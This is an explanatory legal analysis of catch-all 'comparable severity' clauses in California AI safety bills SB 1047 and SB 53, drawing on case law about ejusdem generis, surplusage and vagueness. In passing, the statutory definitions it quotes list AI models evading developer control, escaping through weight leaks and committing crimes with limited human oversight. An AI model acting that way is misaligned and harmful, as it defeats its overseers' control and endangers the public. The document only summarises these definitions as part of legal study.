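# Catch-all clauses for harms of "comparable severity" in legal definitions of catastrophic AI harm

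## Numeric harm definitions, catch-all clauses and how courts read them

A catch-all clause, also called a residual clause, is a general item at the end of a legal list, meant to cover what the named items miss. Such clauses appear in criminal codes, city charters and insurance policies. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on artificial intelligence that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, included one in its list of AI harms. The list gave a dollar figure for damage but no number for "mass casualties", and it ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity". No court has interpreted that clause, but courts have interpreted similar clauses for well over a century, and their rules are the best available guide to what it could have meant.

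### Why legislatures count deaths and dollars

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, became law in California in 2025 and uses a numeric definition of harm. It covers frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things the law lists: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a harm must therefore meet requirements for both type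 and size.

Figures let a company tell roughly in advance which disasters count. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, mostly criticize SB 53's design but grant that its figures give clear trigger points. Figures also suit the way risk analysts work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its misuse thresholds on expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) and separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, it would add 0.2 expected deaths a year. An analyst can't do this calculation for "grave harm" without first putting a number on it.

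The list of types has a different rationale. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill follows expert advice to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger that frontier models add to what search engines and other older technology already allowed. The committee says each item on the list used to require an expert. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted still more bright-line rules, and complained that the bill's whistleblower section relied on the phrase "specific and substantial danger", which they considered too subjective.

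A numeric threshold doesn't settle every dispute. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the 50-person and billion-dollar standard "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous". That seems too harsh on the numbers but about right on the words around them, because the parties could agree that 51 people died and still dispute whether a model "materially contributed" to the deaths.

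The more serious problem is that a closed list, which covers only the items it names, can exclude a harm because of its type, however large it is. The committee's analysis describes "systemic risks" from frontier models and calls the potential implications for labor displacement, inequality, democracy and human rights profound, but SB 53's list includes none of these.

A list can also miss a harm because no one measures it in deaths or dollars. Gomez and colleagues ran ten AI incidents through a set of eight criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. Two of them, a wave of non-consensual deepfake images and psychological harm to chatbot users, stayed at level 3 out of 5 in every single category of harm when scored against numerical descriptions, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. Distress, emotional dependence and violated dignity simply had no place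 on the scale. (Elsewhere in the same paper the deepfakes, taken together, rate a 4 or 5. Once the numbers run out, even one team of authors can grade the same harm two ways.)

Gomez and colleagues find two further gaps that a catch-all clause would not obviously close. SB 53 applies to a "single incident", so it does not add up harms that accumulate, such as deepfakes arriving at about 6,700 an hour. It also leaves out moderate harms, such as a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both numeric thresholds. The legislature presumably meant to exclude moderate harms.

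### Three forms of catch-all clause

Suppose a ferry company charges extra for "kayaks, canoes, surfboards" and wants a last item to cover the rest. It could write:

- "and any other item", a bare catch-all with no test of its own;
- "and other sports equipment", which ties the catch-all to a type;
- "and other items of comparable size", which ties it to a level, here of bulk.

The wording of a catch-all clause affects what it covers. If a baggage fee applies to a list of items and other "sports equipment", a passenger pays for a tennis racket but not a cello. If the list instead ends with items of "comparable size", the passenger pays for the cello but not the racket. The words "any other item" would literally cover both, but courts often read such words more narrowly. The last item in SB 1047's list of harms is similar to the "comparable size" clause. It is a comparable-severity clause,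 which covers other harms if they are about as serious as the listed ones.

### The rules of reading

Under a rule called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", courts read general words after a list as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items. In a ferry tariff, "kayaks, canoes, surfboards and any other item" would cover a paddleboard but not a handbag. Wexler (2020), a law professor at Boston University, describes the pattern as "A, B, C, and any other Z", and notes that "other sports" after walking, swimming, biking and running would probably exclude automobile racing.

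*Noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates") is the broader principle that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. If the tariff listed "kayaks, canoes and boards", "boards" would mean surfboards, not planks of timber. Ziemnick (2025), in *The Association Game*, treats *ejusdem generis* as a close relative with the same weakness, which is that someone has to find the common theme. Kayaks, canoes and surfboards are all gear for water sports, but they are also all long, rigid and awkward to stow, so whether the tariff covers a ladder depends on which theme a judge picks. Some scholars suspect that judges choose themes to suit their own policy preferences. Ziemnick proposes that courts set out the competing themes and explain their choice.

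Under the rule against surplusage, courts avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. If "any other item" covered every handbag, the company could have written "any item" without listing kayaks, canoes and surfboards. The rule also weighs against reading the phrase to cover only those three things, because it would then add nothing to the list.

Section 3534 of the California Civil Code has stated a version of *ejusdem generis* since 1872. It reads, in full: "Particular expressions qualify those which are general." The California Supreme Court treated that sentence as a statement of *ejusdem generis* in 1935. In *Martin v. Holiday Inns, Inc.* (1988), a state appeals court relied on it to hold that a truck and trailer were not in the same class as "wearing apparel, trunks, valises or baggage".

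The fullest modern statement of *ejusdem generis*, the rule that confines general words to things similar to those the legislature listed, is in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Arias* (2008). Police had found methamphetamine behind a car's dashboard panel, and a jury convicted the driver of possessing a "false compartment". The statute defined that as any space intended or designed to hide drugs, "including, but not limited to" three examples. Each example involved a change to the vehicle, such as factory equipment that someone had "modified, altered, or changed", and the prosecution had no evidence that anyone had changed this car. The court held that unmodified factory equipment fell outside the definition, both because of *ejusdem generis* and because including it would leave the words "modified, altered, or changed" with no effect (surplusage). The court added that it applies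 the rule "with stringency" in criminal cases.

New York courts cite section 239 of McKinney's Statutes, a guide to interpretation published with the state's laws. Under that section, as reported in *Velez v. Rossetti*, "other" after a list generally means "other such like" and covers only things "not of a quality superior to or different from those specifically enumerated".

The wording of the catch-all clause mattered in *People v Watts* (2018), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Rodney Watts had sold counterfeit concert tickets. The forgery statute listed deeds, wills, contracts, credit cards and a few other documents, followed by any "other instrument" that may "affect a legal right, interest, obligation or status". Watts argued that the listed items had a narrower common theme, as formal documents whose value does not come from physical possession alone. The court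 answered that the list includes commercial instruments, and that a check made out to "cash" is one even though its value comes from possession. It assumed that *ejusdem generis* applied but still ruled against Watts, because the statute itself named the common class and a ticket falls within it by giving its holder a right to enter. Courts in New York and elsewhere have applied similar wording to gift cards, building permits and medical records.

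### When courts set the rule aside

*Ejusdem generis* is a presumption about what a legislature probably meant, and better evidence of that meaning overrides it. The US Supreme Court in *United States v. Mescall* (1909) called it only an aid to finding the real intent. A decade later the Court declined to let it frustrate a statute's purpose, and held that a ban on carriers collecting payment for certain shipments also covered the seller's own agent. *Mescall* also makes an exception when the listed items already exhaust their kind. The general words must then refer to something outside that kind, since they would otherwise refer to nothing.

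In *People v. Kaye* (1914), a building owner faced an order from New York's fire commissioner. The city charter let the commissioner require hoses, buckets, axes, fire doors and "other means of preventing and extinguishing fires". The owner argued that, under the rule of *ejusdem generis*, the last phrase covered only things like hoses and axes. The Court of Appeals thought this too narrow for a law whose purpose was to stop fires, and held that the phrase covered automatic sprinklers. *Browning v. Adamson* records that the vote was four to three, and that an earlier decision in the same line, which the Court of Appeals had affirmed, did apply the rule. A law's purpose can therefore limit *ejusdem generis*, but judges can disagree about when it does.

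Drafters sometimes write "including, but not limited to" to keep courts from applying *ejusdem generis*. In *Arias* that failed, at least for the factory equipment. Justice Marvin Baxter agreed that Arias's conviction could not stand but objected to this part of the reasoning. He called the canons "merely aids", never a "magical incantation", and said they should not apply when a law gives a few examples of a broad class or when there is no evident reason to exclude the unlisted item. He cited federal and state decisions that treat "including, but not limited to" as enough to displace *ejusdem generis* altogether.

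### Similarity in kind and similarity in degree

The Latin phrase doesn't specify in what respect things must be alike, and that question underlies the disagreement in *Arias*. Harms can be similar in kind, meaning in their type or how they come about, or in degree, meaning in how serious they are, whatever their type. If a model helps someone poison a reservoir and ten people fall ill, the harm resembles SB 53's weapons item in kind but is far less serious. If a model wrecks a national election, the harm is arguably similar to that item in degree, but hardly at all in kind.

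Neither the *Arias* majority nor Baxter was careless with the text, but they compared different things. The majority looked at how the hiding place came about and found no modification. Baxter looked at the harm, which he said was the same whether the factory or a back-street garage had built the false compartment.

The majority had a precedent for its choice in *People v. Thomas* (1945), which *Arias* quotes. California's murder statute then made it first-degree murder to kill by poison, lying in wait, torture or "any other kind of willful, deliberate, and premeditated killing". Every killing results in death, so a comparison by degree of harm would have excluded nothing. The court instead limited the clause to killings of the same general kind as the named ones, involving more reflection than a bare intent to kill may involve.

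In New York's formula, "different" refers to kind, while "superior" is closer to degree. Taken literally, the formula would exclude a harm much graver than anything on the list. That would be a perverse result in a safety law, so a court would probably rely on the exception for legislative intent.

When the clause itself makes degree the test, *Watts* suggests that a court applies that test and includes any harm that meets it. But a court could also require an unlisted harm to be both as serious as the listed ones and of the same general type. The phrase "other similar" allows this reading because it doesn't specify how things must be similar. In *People v Sengupta*, a New York appeals court quotes a 1979 decision on "other similar justification" for the view that the specific words before such a phrase limit its meaning.

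A test of degree also needs a scale for ranking dissimilar harms, which a test of kind doesn't need. The figures in a numeric definition provide one for deaths and for dollars, but they help very little in judging how many manipulated votes are as bad as 51 deaths.

### When a law is too vague

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine in American constitutional law, courts strike down laws that are too unclear, which limits how vague a catch-all clause can be. The US Supreme Court gave the standard account in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), using a test from an earlier case. A law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It must also give explicit standards to the people who enforce it, so that police officers, judges and juries do not make policy case by case.

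The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sued before the village had enforced the rule against it, and lost. The Supreme Court explained that how much vagueness the Constitution tolerates depends on the type of law. In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, Rice likens this to tiered review, in which judges categorize a law and then apply stricter or looser scrutiny.

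Courts apply a looser vagueness test to economic regulation because its subject is often narrower and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act. Businesses can also ask the regulator what the law means. Laws with civil penalties can be less precise than those with criminal penalties because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. Requiring that the violator acted knowingly also makes a law less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Courts apply a stricter test to a law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right. The Court also noted that an agency can often cure an unclear economic rule by issuing regulations that narrow it. This remedy is available only if an agency has the power to issue them.

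In 1982 the Supreme Court required anyone challenging such a law as a whole to show that it was vague in all its applications. It dropped that requirement in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), when it struck down a catch-all clause in a federal sentencing law. That change did not affect the reasons for judging civil economic rules more leniently, and those reasons fit AI safety laws fairly well. SB 53 punishes violations with civil penalties of up to $1 million, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who can afford lawyers.

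### Coverage and predictability

Catch-all clauses from very different areas of law can be compared by their coverage and predictability. Coverage is how many of the harms a law aims at fall within its definition. The charter in *Kaye* aimed at fires, and its catch-all increased coverage by bringing in sprinklers, a good way of stopping fires that its list had left out. Predictability is how well people can tell beforehand what a definition covers, and how far judges agree on it. *Kaye*, decided by four votes to three, did less well on this measure than *Watts*, which was unanimous. Predictability is also a more demanding standard than the vagueness doctrine. For example, the Hoffman Estates ordinance survived in the Supreme Court even though testimony from the village's president, its police chief and the attorney who drafted it had revealed confusion about which items it covered.

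## California's SB 1047 and its clause on harms of comparable severity

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for and guard against "critical harms", and to report incidents that made such harms more likely. Nearly every duty in the bill depended on the definition of critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses passed the final version at the end of August. It applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensively retrained versions of them.

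### The four items in the definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as enrolled and sent to Governor Newsom, lists four types of critical harm. In each case a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

- (A), the weapons item, covers the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
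- (B), the cyberattack item, covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model must carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it.
- (C), the autonomous-crime item, covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct with limited human oversight. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It must also be something that would be a crime if a human did it, and a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
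- (D), the comparable-severity clause, covers "other grave harms to public safety and security" if their severity is comparable to that of the harms in (A) to (C).

The bill does not define "mass casualties". Casualties can include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency planners often use the phrase for any event with more patients than local services can treat, which would set a lower threshold in a rural county than in Los Angeles. A commenter on *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), a blog post by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, asked how much nerve gas would be enough and whether a simple fertilizer bomb would qualify. SB 53 later used a number instead.

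The bill doesn't define "mass casualties", and this also affects clause (D), because mass casualties are one of the two benchmarks for "comparable severity". The other benchmark has a figure, $500 million of damage, but the bill doesn't define "damage" either. A court could try to convert one benchmark into the other by putting a dollar value on a life. At $10 million per life, $500 million would equal 50 deaths, and at $5 million it would equal 100. But the bill doesn't set a value, and nothing in it shows that the drafters meant the two thresholds to be equal.

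It is also unclear which of the listed harms an unlisted one has to match. The weapons item requires mass casualties, while the cyberattack and autonomous-crime items can be met by property damage alone. If an unlisted harm only has to match the least serious listed one, the minimum for clause (D) is about $500 million. If it has to be comparable to all of them, it is not clear that any amount of property damage would be enough. The lower minimum seems the more natural reading, since the legislature had already decided that $500 million of damage can be a critical harm.

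Three exclusions apply to the whole definition, including clause (D). The bill excludes harms from information in a model's output if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information in public sources other than covered models. It also excludes harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause them. Finally, it excludes harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. All three concern the link between the model and the harm, so they would have kept some cases out of clause (D) but do not clarify what type of harm belongs there.

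### From "threats" to "grave harms"

The words "comparable severity" were in the bill from the start, but the words around them changed.

| Version (2024) | Opening words of clause (D) | Threshold in the cyberattack and autonomous-crime items |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 7 | "Other threats" | $500 million of damage |
| Amended, April 16 | "Other threats" | $500 million of damage |
| Amended, June 5 | "Other grave threats" | $500 million of damage |
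| Committee amendments, June 18 | "Other grave harms" | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| Enrolled, end of August | "Other grave harms" | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |

The introduced bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used a list of harms to define a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable those harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended in mid-April, did not change the list. By early June, the drafters had added the word "grave" to the catch-all clause. Under the rule against surplusage, the word should add meaning, but a harm as severe as mass casualties is already grave. The drafters most likely wanted emphasis, though a cautious judge could still rely on the word to exclude borderline cases.

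The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed "threats" to "harms" in clause (D). In its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee noted that the bill had alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms", and it rewrote everything in terms of critical harms. It gave no separate reason for editing clause (D), so it probably made that change for consistency. The edit also fixed a mismatch in the earlier wording, which had compared threats with harms. A threat can seem severe because it is likely or because its outcome would be terrible, whereas a harm is the outcome itself.

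In June, the committee also added "mass casualties" to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime items. Before then, the cyberattack item measured harm only in dollars, so it would not have covered an attack on a hospital network that killed 500 people but did only $20 million of damage. Only clause (D) could have covered such an attack. The clause's early function was therefore at least partly to cover familiar types of harm that the list measured badly, and a court couldn't safely assume that the drafters wrote it for new types of harm.

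The June amendments also removed a requirement, applied to every item, that the harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee thought this requirement excluded too many harms. It pointed out that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The amendments replaced the requirement with the exclusion for publicly accessible information, which made clause (D) somewhat broader.

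The legislature kept narrowing the listed items. As introduced, the item on autonomous crime covered any violation of the Penal Code. In June it required a serious or violent felony, and the final version limited the mental states and results that count. The final version of the cyberattack item added a requirement that the model conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it. The legislature added no similar limits to clause (D), which covers other harms of comparable severity. The drafting history alone doesn't show whether lawmakers meant that clause to be broad. They knew how to narrow an item and may have chosen not to narrow this one. But after spending months on the other limits, they may not have wanted a vague last item to undo them.

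### Where the definition took effect

Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, as the bill defined it. The protocol had to include a testing procedure for that risk and state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. This is feasible for the weapons item, since a developer can measure how much a model helps people with the relevant laboratory work, but it is much harder to write an objective test for the unnamed grave harms in the catch-all clause.

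Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Most of the other duties required only reasonable care, but the ban had no such wording. So a developer that carefully concluded that clause (D) didn't cover some harm might still have violated the ban if a court later read the clause more broadly.

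After releasing a model, a developer would have had to send California's attorney general an annual statement, signed by a senior officer, assessing the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause. The developer would therefore have had to take a written position on what clause (D) covered. From 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked its compliance every year.

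Developers had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which meant an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The event also had to be one of four types:

- a model acting on its own, without a user's request;
- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces;
- a critical failure of the controls on a model;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

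In principle, this left three days to decide whether an event had raised the risk of some unlisted harm. Clause (D) would seldom have been decisive, though, because an event such as the theft of model weights would usually also have raised the risk of a listed harm, such as cyberattacks.

The definition mattered to employees too. A developer could not stop them from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm if they had reasonable cause to believe in it, and could not retaliate against them for doing so. (This protection extended to models too small to be covered models, although the bill defines critical harm as harm from covered models. A court would have had to ignore a few words somewhere.)

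### What the attorney general could do

The attorney general could sue for any violation, but the largest civil penalty applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, monetary and punitive damages, legal fees, and any other relief the court thought appropriate.

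SB 1047's enrolled text sets an extra condition on civil penalties but not on injunctions, and a single injury can satisfy that condition. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the text too narrowly when it says that an amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) more accurately describes civil penalties in limited circumstances that include actual harm to a person or property.

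A case about clause (D) could therefore have started with a fairly small event. Suppose a model's release led to one death, and the attorney general argued that the developer had released it despite an unreasonable risk of some far larger, unlisted harm. The court would have had to decide whether that harm counted as critical, even though it had not happened.

The final bill also lowered the legal risk of misjudging what the clause covered. In the first versions, a developer seeking to avoid most of the bill's duties had to certify under penalty of perjury that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, including any covered by the catch-all clause. The enrolled bill replaced this with the annual statement and civil remedies, which probably put it under the looser vagueness test that US courts apply to economic regulation.

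Early drafts also gave a new state division the job of issuing guidance. As the Carnegie Endowment notes, later amendments moved oversight and enforcement to the attorney general. Developers still had to consider guidance from the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency could have listed examples for clause (D), but a court would have decided what the clause meant.

### Severity alone, or severity and type

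The wording of clause (D) favors comparing harms only by how serious they are. It refers to "severity" and doesn't require the harms to be alike in any other way. If the drafters had wanted to require similar types of harm, they could have written "similar harms". In *Watts*, the New York case about counterfeit tickets, the court applied the test set out in the statute and included whatever met it. If a California court did the same here, any grave harm to public safety and security that was about as serious as the listed harms would count.

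The committee's analysis gives this reading some support. The committee summarized the bill as prohibiting the use of models only in extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of "mass casualties or massive economic damages", which describes critical harm by its size and leaves out how it comes about. But a summary is weak evidence, and elsewhere the committee added the words "as specified".

The rule against surplusage supports the opposite reading, that an unlisted harm must resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in severity. Suppose criminals use a covered model to clone the voices of company executives and steal $600 million. The cyberattack item does not apply, because nobody attacked critical infrastructure. The autonomous-crime item does not apply, because people ran the scheme from beginning to end. If $600 million is enough by itself for clause (D), the fraud is still a critical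 harm, and so is every other loss above $500 million. The words "critical infrastructure" and "limited human oversight" would then exclude nothing. The California Supreme Court reasoned the same way about the false compartment in *Arias*.

One good reply is that the listed items would still work as shortcuts. An attorney general who proved $500 million of damage from a model's autonomous crimes would not also have to prove that the harm was grave, that it affected public safety and security, or that it was comparable in severity to the listed harms. For an unlisted harm, all of that would be open to dispute. The limits in the cyberattack and autonomous-crime items would then determine which harms count automatically.

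The other reply is that clause (D) has to relax some of the limits, or it would itself be surplusage, because a harm that met every condition of a listed item would already be on the list. The voice-cloning fraud differs from the autonomous-crime item only in that humans were in charge, and a court would need a reason to treat that condition as essential and another as optional. That reason would have to come from a theme the listed items share, and there are several. A weapon, a cyberattack and a crime are all wrongful acts, they are mostly sudden and violent or destructive, and each requires the model to do something dangerous itself or give significant help. Large-scale fraud is a wrongful act, but it isn't violent or destructive in the same way. So a judge who requires similarity in kind still has to choose the kind, which is the weakness Ziemnick identifies in rules of this sort.

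A smaller problem is whether clause (D) covers harms that fall just short of a listed threshold. A cyberattack on a power grid that does $450 million of damage misses the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks, but the two amounts are surely comparable. Counting the attack under clause (D) would make an exact threshold approximate. A court could avoid this by reading the word "other" to limit the clause to types of harm not listed, so that listed types must meet their own thresholds. That result is hard to explain if severity is the clause's only test.

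A California court would probably have required an unlisted harm to resemble the listed harms in kind as well as degree, at least if the harm was purely financial. California courts presume such a requirement under *ejusdem generis*, and the surplusage argument is strongest when an unlisted harm shares only a dollar amount with the listed ones. The prediction is much less certain for harms that kill many people. A judge would be reluctant to hold that thousands of deaths fell outside a public safety law because of how they were caused, and the legislature's findings refer to avoiding "the most severe risks". The court in *Arias* also applied its rule especially strictly because the case was criminal, while SB 1047 relied on civil remedies.

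### "Public safety and security" as a limit

Clause (D) covers only harms to "public safety and security". This is its one limit that doesn't depend on any comparison, and it excludes some large losses under either reading. For example, a covered model that helps one company take $2 billion of business from a rival severely harms the rival but doesn't make the public less safe.

It is harder to say whether the phrase excludes financial harm to many people. In its findings, the legislature uses the same phrase to warn of "novel threats to public safety and security", and gives weapons of mass destruction and weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities as examples. The section on penalties mentions theft and harm to property separately from threats to public safety. Both passages suggest that the phrase means something close to physical danger.

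The word "other" suggests a wider reading of "public safety and security". If clause (D) covers "other" grave harms to public safety and security, then the harms in (A) to (C) must also be harms of that kind, and the autonomous-crime item includes $500 million of property loss in which nobody is hurt. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure also lists "economic security" alongside "physical security". The state could argue that "security" on its own includes both, while a developer could respond that the drafters specified "economic" where they meant to include it.

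So the phrase would stop clause (D) from covering every loss above $500 million, which somewhat weakens the surplusage argument. The voice-cloning case remains unsettled, because a fraud on that scale could plausibly count as either a threat to public security or a very large private theft.

### What critics and supporters made of the clause

Industry groups quoted clause (D) but hardly discussed it. In a March 2024 letter from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), eight business associations called the definition of hazardous capability "so broad" and included the words "comparable severity" in their example. Their main complaint in that passage was that a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. They did not name a harm that the clause would wrongly cover or propose alternative wording. In May, ten associations repeated the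 passage almost word for word in SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024).

The technology industry group Chamber of Progress complained in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". This is an exaggeration, since even a test based only on severity excludes almost everything that goes wrong with software. But the group had a fair point about clause (D), the only item that required developers to consider unlisted harms.

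Legislative staff and lawyers mostly paraphrased. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shortens the clause to "Other comparably severe threats to public safety and security" and adds no explanation. A law-firm summary on Inside Global Tech restates it in one sentence. (The same summary applies the $500 million figure to the weapons item, which in the enrolled bill has no dollar figure. A chemical attack that contaminated a port but hurt few people would therefore have needed clause (D).)

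Some defenders of the bill were confident that the clause was narrow. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* says the threshold is extremely high and excludes phishing attacks, scams and "other serious felonies", just before it lists threats of comparable severity among the things the bill covers. This is right about ordinary scams, but the article doesn't explain why a scam costing $600 million would be excluded.

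In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz rejected the claim that any harms adding up to $500 million would count, and said that the bill clearly did not apply to diffuse harms such as medical errors or phishing emails. He still recommended amending clause (D), "mostly to reassure people", to require damage that was "acute and concentrated". Occasional medical mistakes by a model that was useful overall would not have qualified. The amendment would have added a test of the kind of harm, based on how it is distributed and how suddenly it arrives.

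The enrolled bill has no "acute and concentrated" test, though it does adjust its dollar figures for inflation, which Mowshowitz had also suggested. A court shouldn't infer much from the omission, since there is no sign that lawmakers considered and rejected the wording. But the omission left open whether thousands of separate small harms add up to one grave harm, which clause (D) doesn't address. The cyberattack item, by contrast, refers to a "series" of attacks.

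### Deepfakes, fraud and a bet at 2:1

The most direct argument about clause (D) took place on an internet forum, mainly among people without legal training. One participant asked why the bill would not cover voice-cloning fraud or deepfake pornography. Some frauds cost $500 million, and the participant thought a jury might find as much damage if someone used a model to make sexual images of thousands of children. That figure is plausible, since $100,000 for each of 5,000 victims comes to $500 million. But the bill refers to "damage" rather than "damages", the money a jury awards, and it is uncertain whether "damage" includes emotional distress.

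One person replied that emotional harm could never qualify, because the $500 million in damage had to come from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from autonomous conduct that led to death, injury or property loss. Others pointed out that this ignored clause (D). The same person then said it was hard to imagine a court extending the clause to something so different in kind from the listed items. This is the *ejusdem generis* argument in everyday language.

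Someone answered by citing a California court's ruling that bees could count as "fish" under the state's endangered species law. As the skeptic pointed out, the state's code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, so the court was following a definition. If anything, the case suggests that California judges take statutory definitions literally, and a literal reading of clause (D) favors comparing harms by degree alone.

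Another participant offered to bet, at odds of 2:1, that courts would not treat deepfaked sexual images of children as a grave harm of comparable severity. If this meant risking two dollars to win one, it implies at least two-thirds confidence. The participant also warned that non-lawyers can rarely be confident about such things. This is far from certainty, and a developer might have had to answer the same question before releasing a model.

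The same participant also thought the example would fail for two reasons that don't depend on clause (D). First, image generators cost too little to train to be covered models. Second, cheaper models could already produce such images, so the exclusion for publicly accessible information might apply. The original questioner objected that a new fake image of a particular person isn't information that anyone could have found elsewhere. The committee's analysis somewhat supports this objection. According to the bill's author and sponsors, the exclusion was meant to cover information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online.

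Clause (D) might be unnecessary if a model ran an extortion scheme largely by itself, making deepfakes and emailing threats. The scheme would be a crime and the victims' payments would be property loss, so the item on autonomous crime could cover it if the damage reached $500 million. The dispute over clause (D) therefore matters most for fraud and deepfakes that people direct, and for harm that consists mainly of distress.

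In another online exchange, a critic of the bill imagined Newsom seeing a false political image from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and calling the attorney general to demand a shutdown. A defender of the bill replied that the attorney general would have to prove harm on the scale of $500 million in damage or mass casualties, and would probably lose. The critic answered that the bill's phrase "other grave harms to public safety and security" could easily cover such an image.

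The critic's view is weak as a prediction about courts, because a single false image is nowhere near as severe as the listed harms, and a law that threatens free speech faces a stricter vagueness test than ordinary economic regulation. But the critic expected most of the effect to come from official guidance and developers' caution, and proposed a bet that the new state board would issue "best practices" on misinformation. The defender called this a much weaker claim, because non-binding guidance is not a court judgment. It is also a more plausible claim, since the bill required developers to consider state guidance, and a company unsure what clause (D) covered would have had good reason to follow advice that no court would have enforced.

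## "Any other" and "otherwise" clauses in the US Supreme Court, 2001 to 2026

SB 1047's catch-all clause at least specified severity as the basis for comparison. Many catch-all clauses specify no basis, so a judge has to decide what the listed items have in common before deciding what else belongs with them. The US Supreme Court has done this several times with one clause of the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Act requires courts to enforce most agreements to arbitrate, meaning to have a private arbitrator decide a dispute instead of a court. It exempts the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". Courts can't use the Act to make these workers arbitrate, even if they signed an agreement to do so.

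### A sales job at Circuit City

Saint Clair Adams applied for a job at the electronics chain Circuit City in 1995 and signed a form agreeing to arbitrate any future dispute. Two years after the company hired him as a sales counselor, he sued it for discrimination in a California court, and the company asked a federal court to order arbitration. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Adams because it read the exemption to cover all employment contracts. Every other federal appeals court that had considered the question limited the exemption to transportation workers.

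In *Circuit City Stores, Inc. v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court agreed with the other appeals courts by a vote of five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that if "any other class of workers" covered everyone, Congress had no need to mention seamen or railroad employees. He then applied *ejusdem generis*, the rule that confines general words to things like the listed ones, and concluded that the exemption covers only transportation workers, because of their "necessary role in the free flow of goods". Adams sold electronics in a store, so the exemption did not protect him.

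Kennedy's second argument didn't depend on the list. Congress usually writes "affecting commerce" or "involving commerce" when it wants to use all of its power over commerce. "Engaged in commerce" is narrower, and Kennedy would have rejected Adams's reading even if the phrase had stood alone. So *Circuit City* is weaker evidence for the force of *ejusdem generis* than it first appears.

The majority also had to explain why Congress would exempt transportation workers in particular. Kennedy pointed out that by 1925 federal law already provided ways to settle disputes for seamen and railroad employees, and inferred that Congress did not want to disturb those procedures. Justice David Souter replied in dissent that a wish to protect existing laws would explain why Congress named these two groups, but not why the general words should cover only similar workers. He thought Congress mentioned seamen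 and railroad employees out of caution and then exempted everyone else it had the power to exempt.

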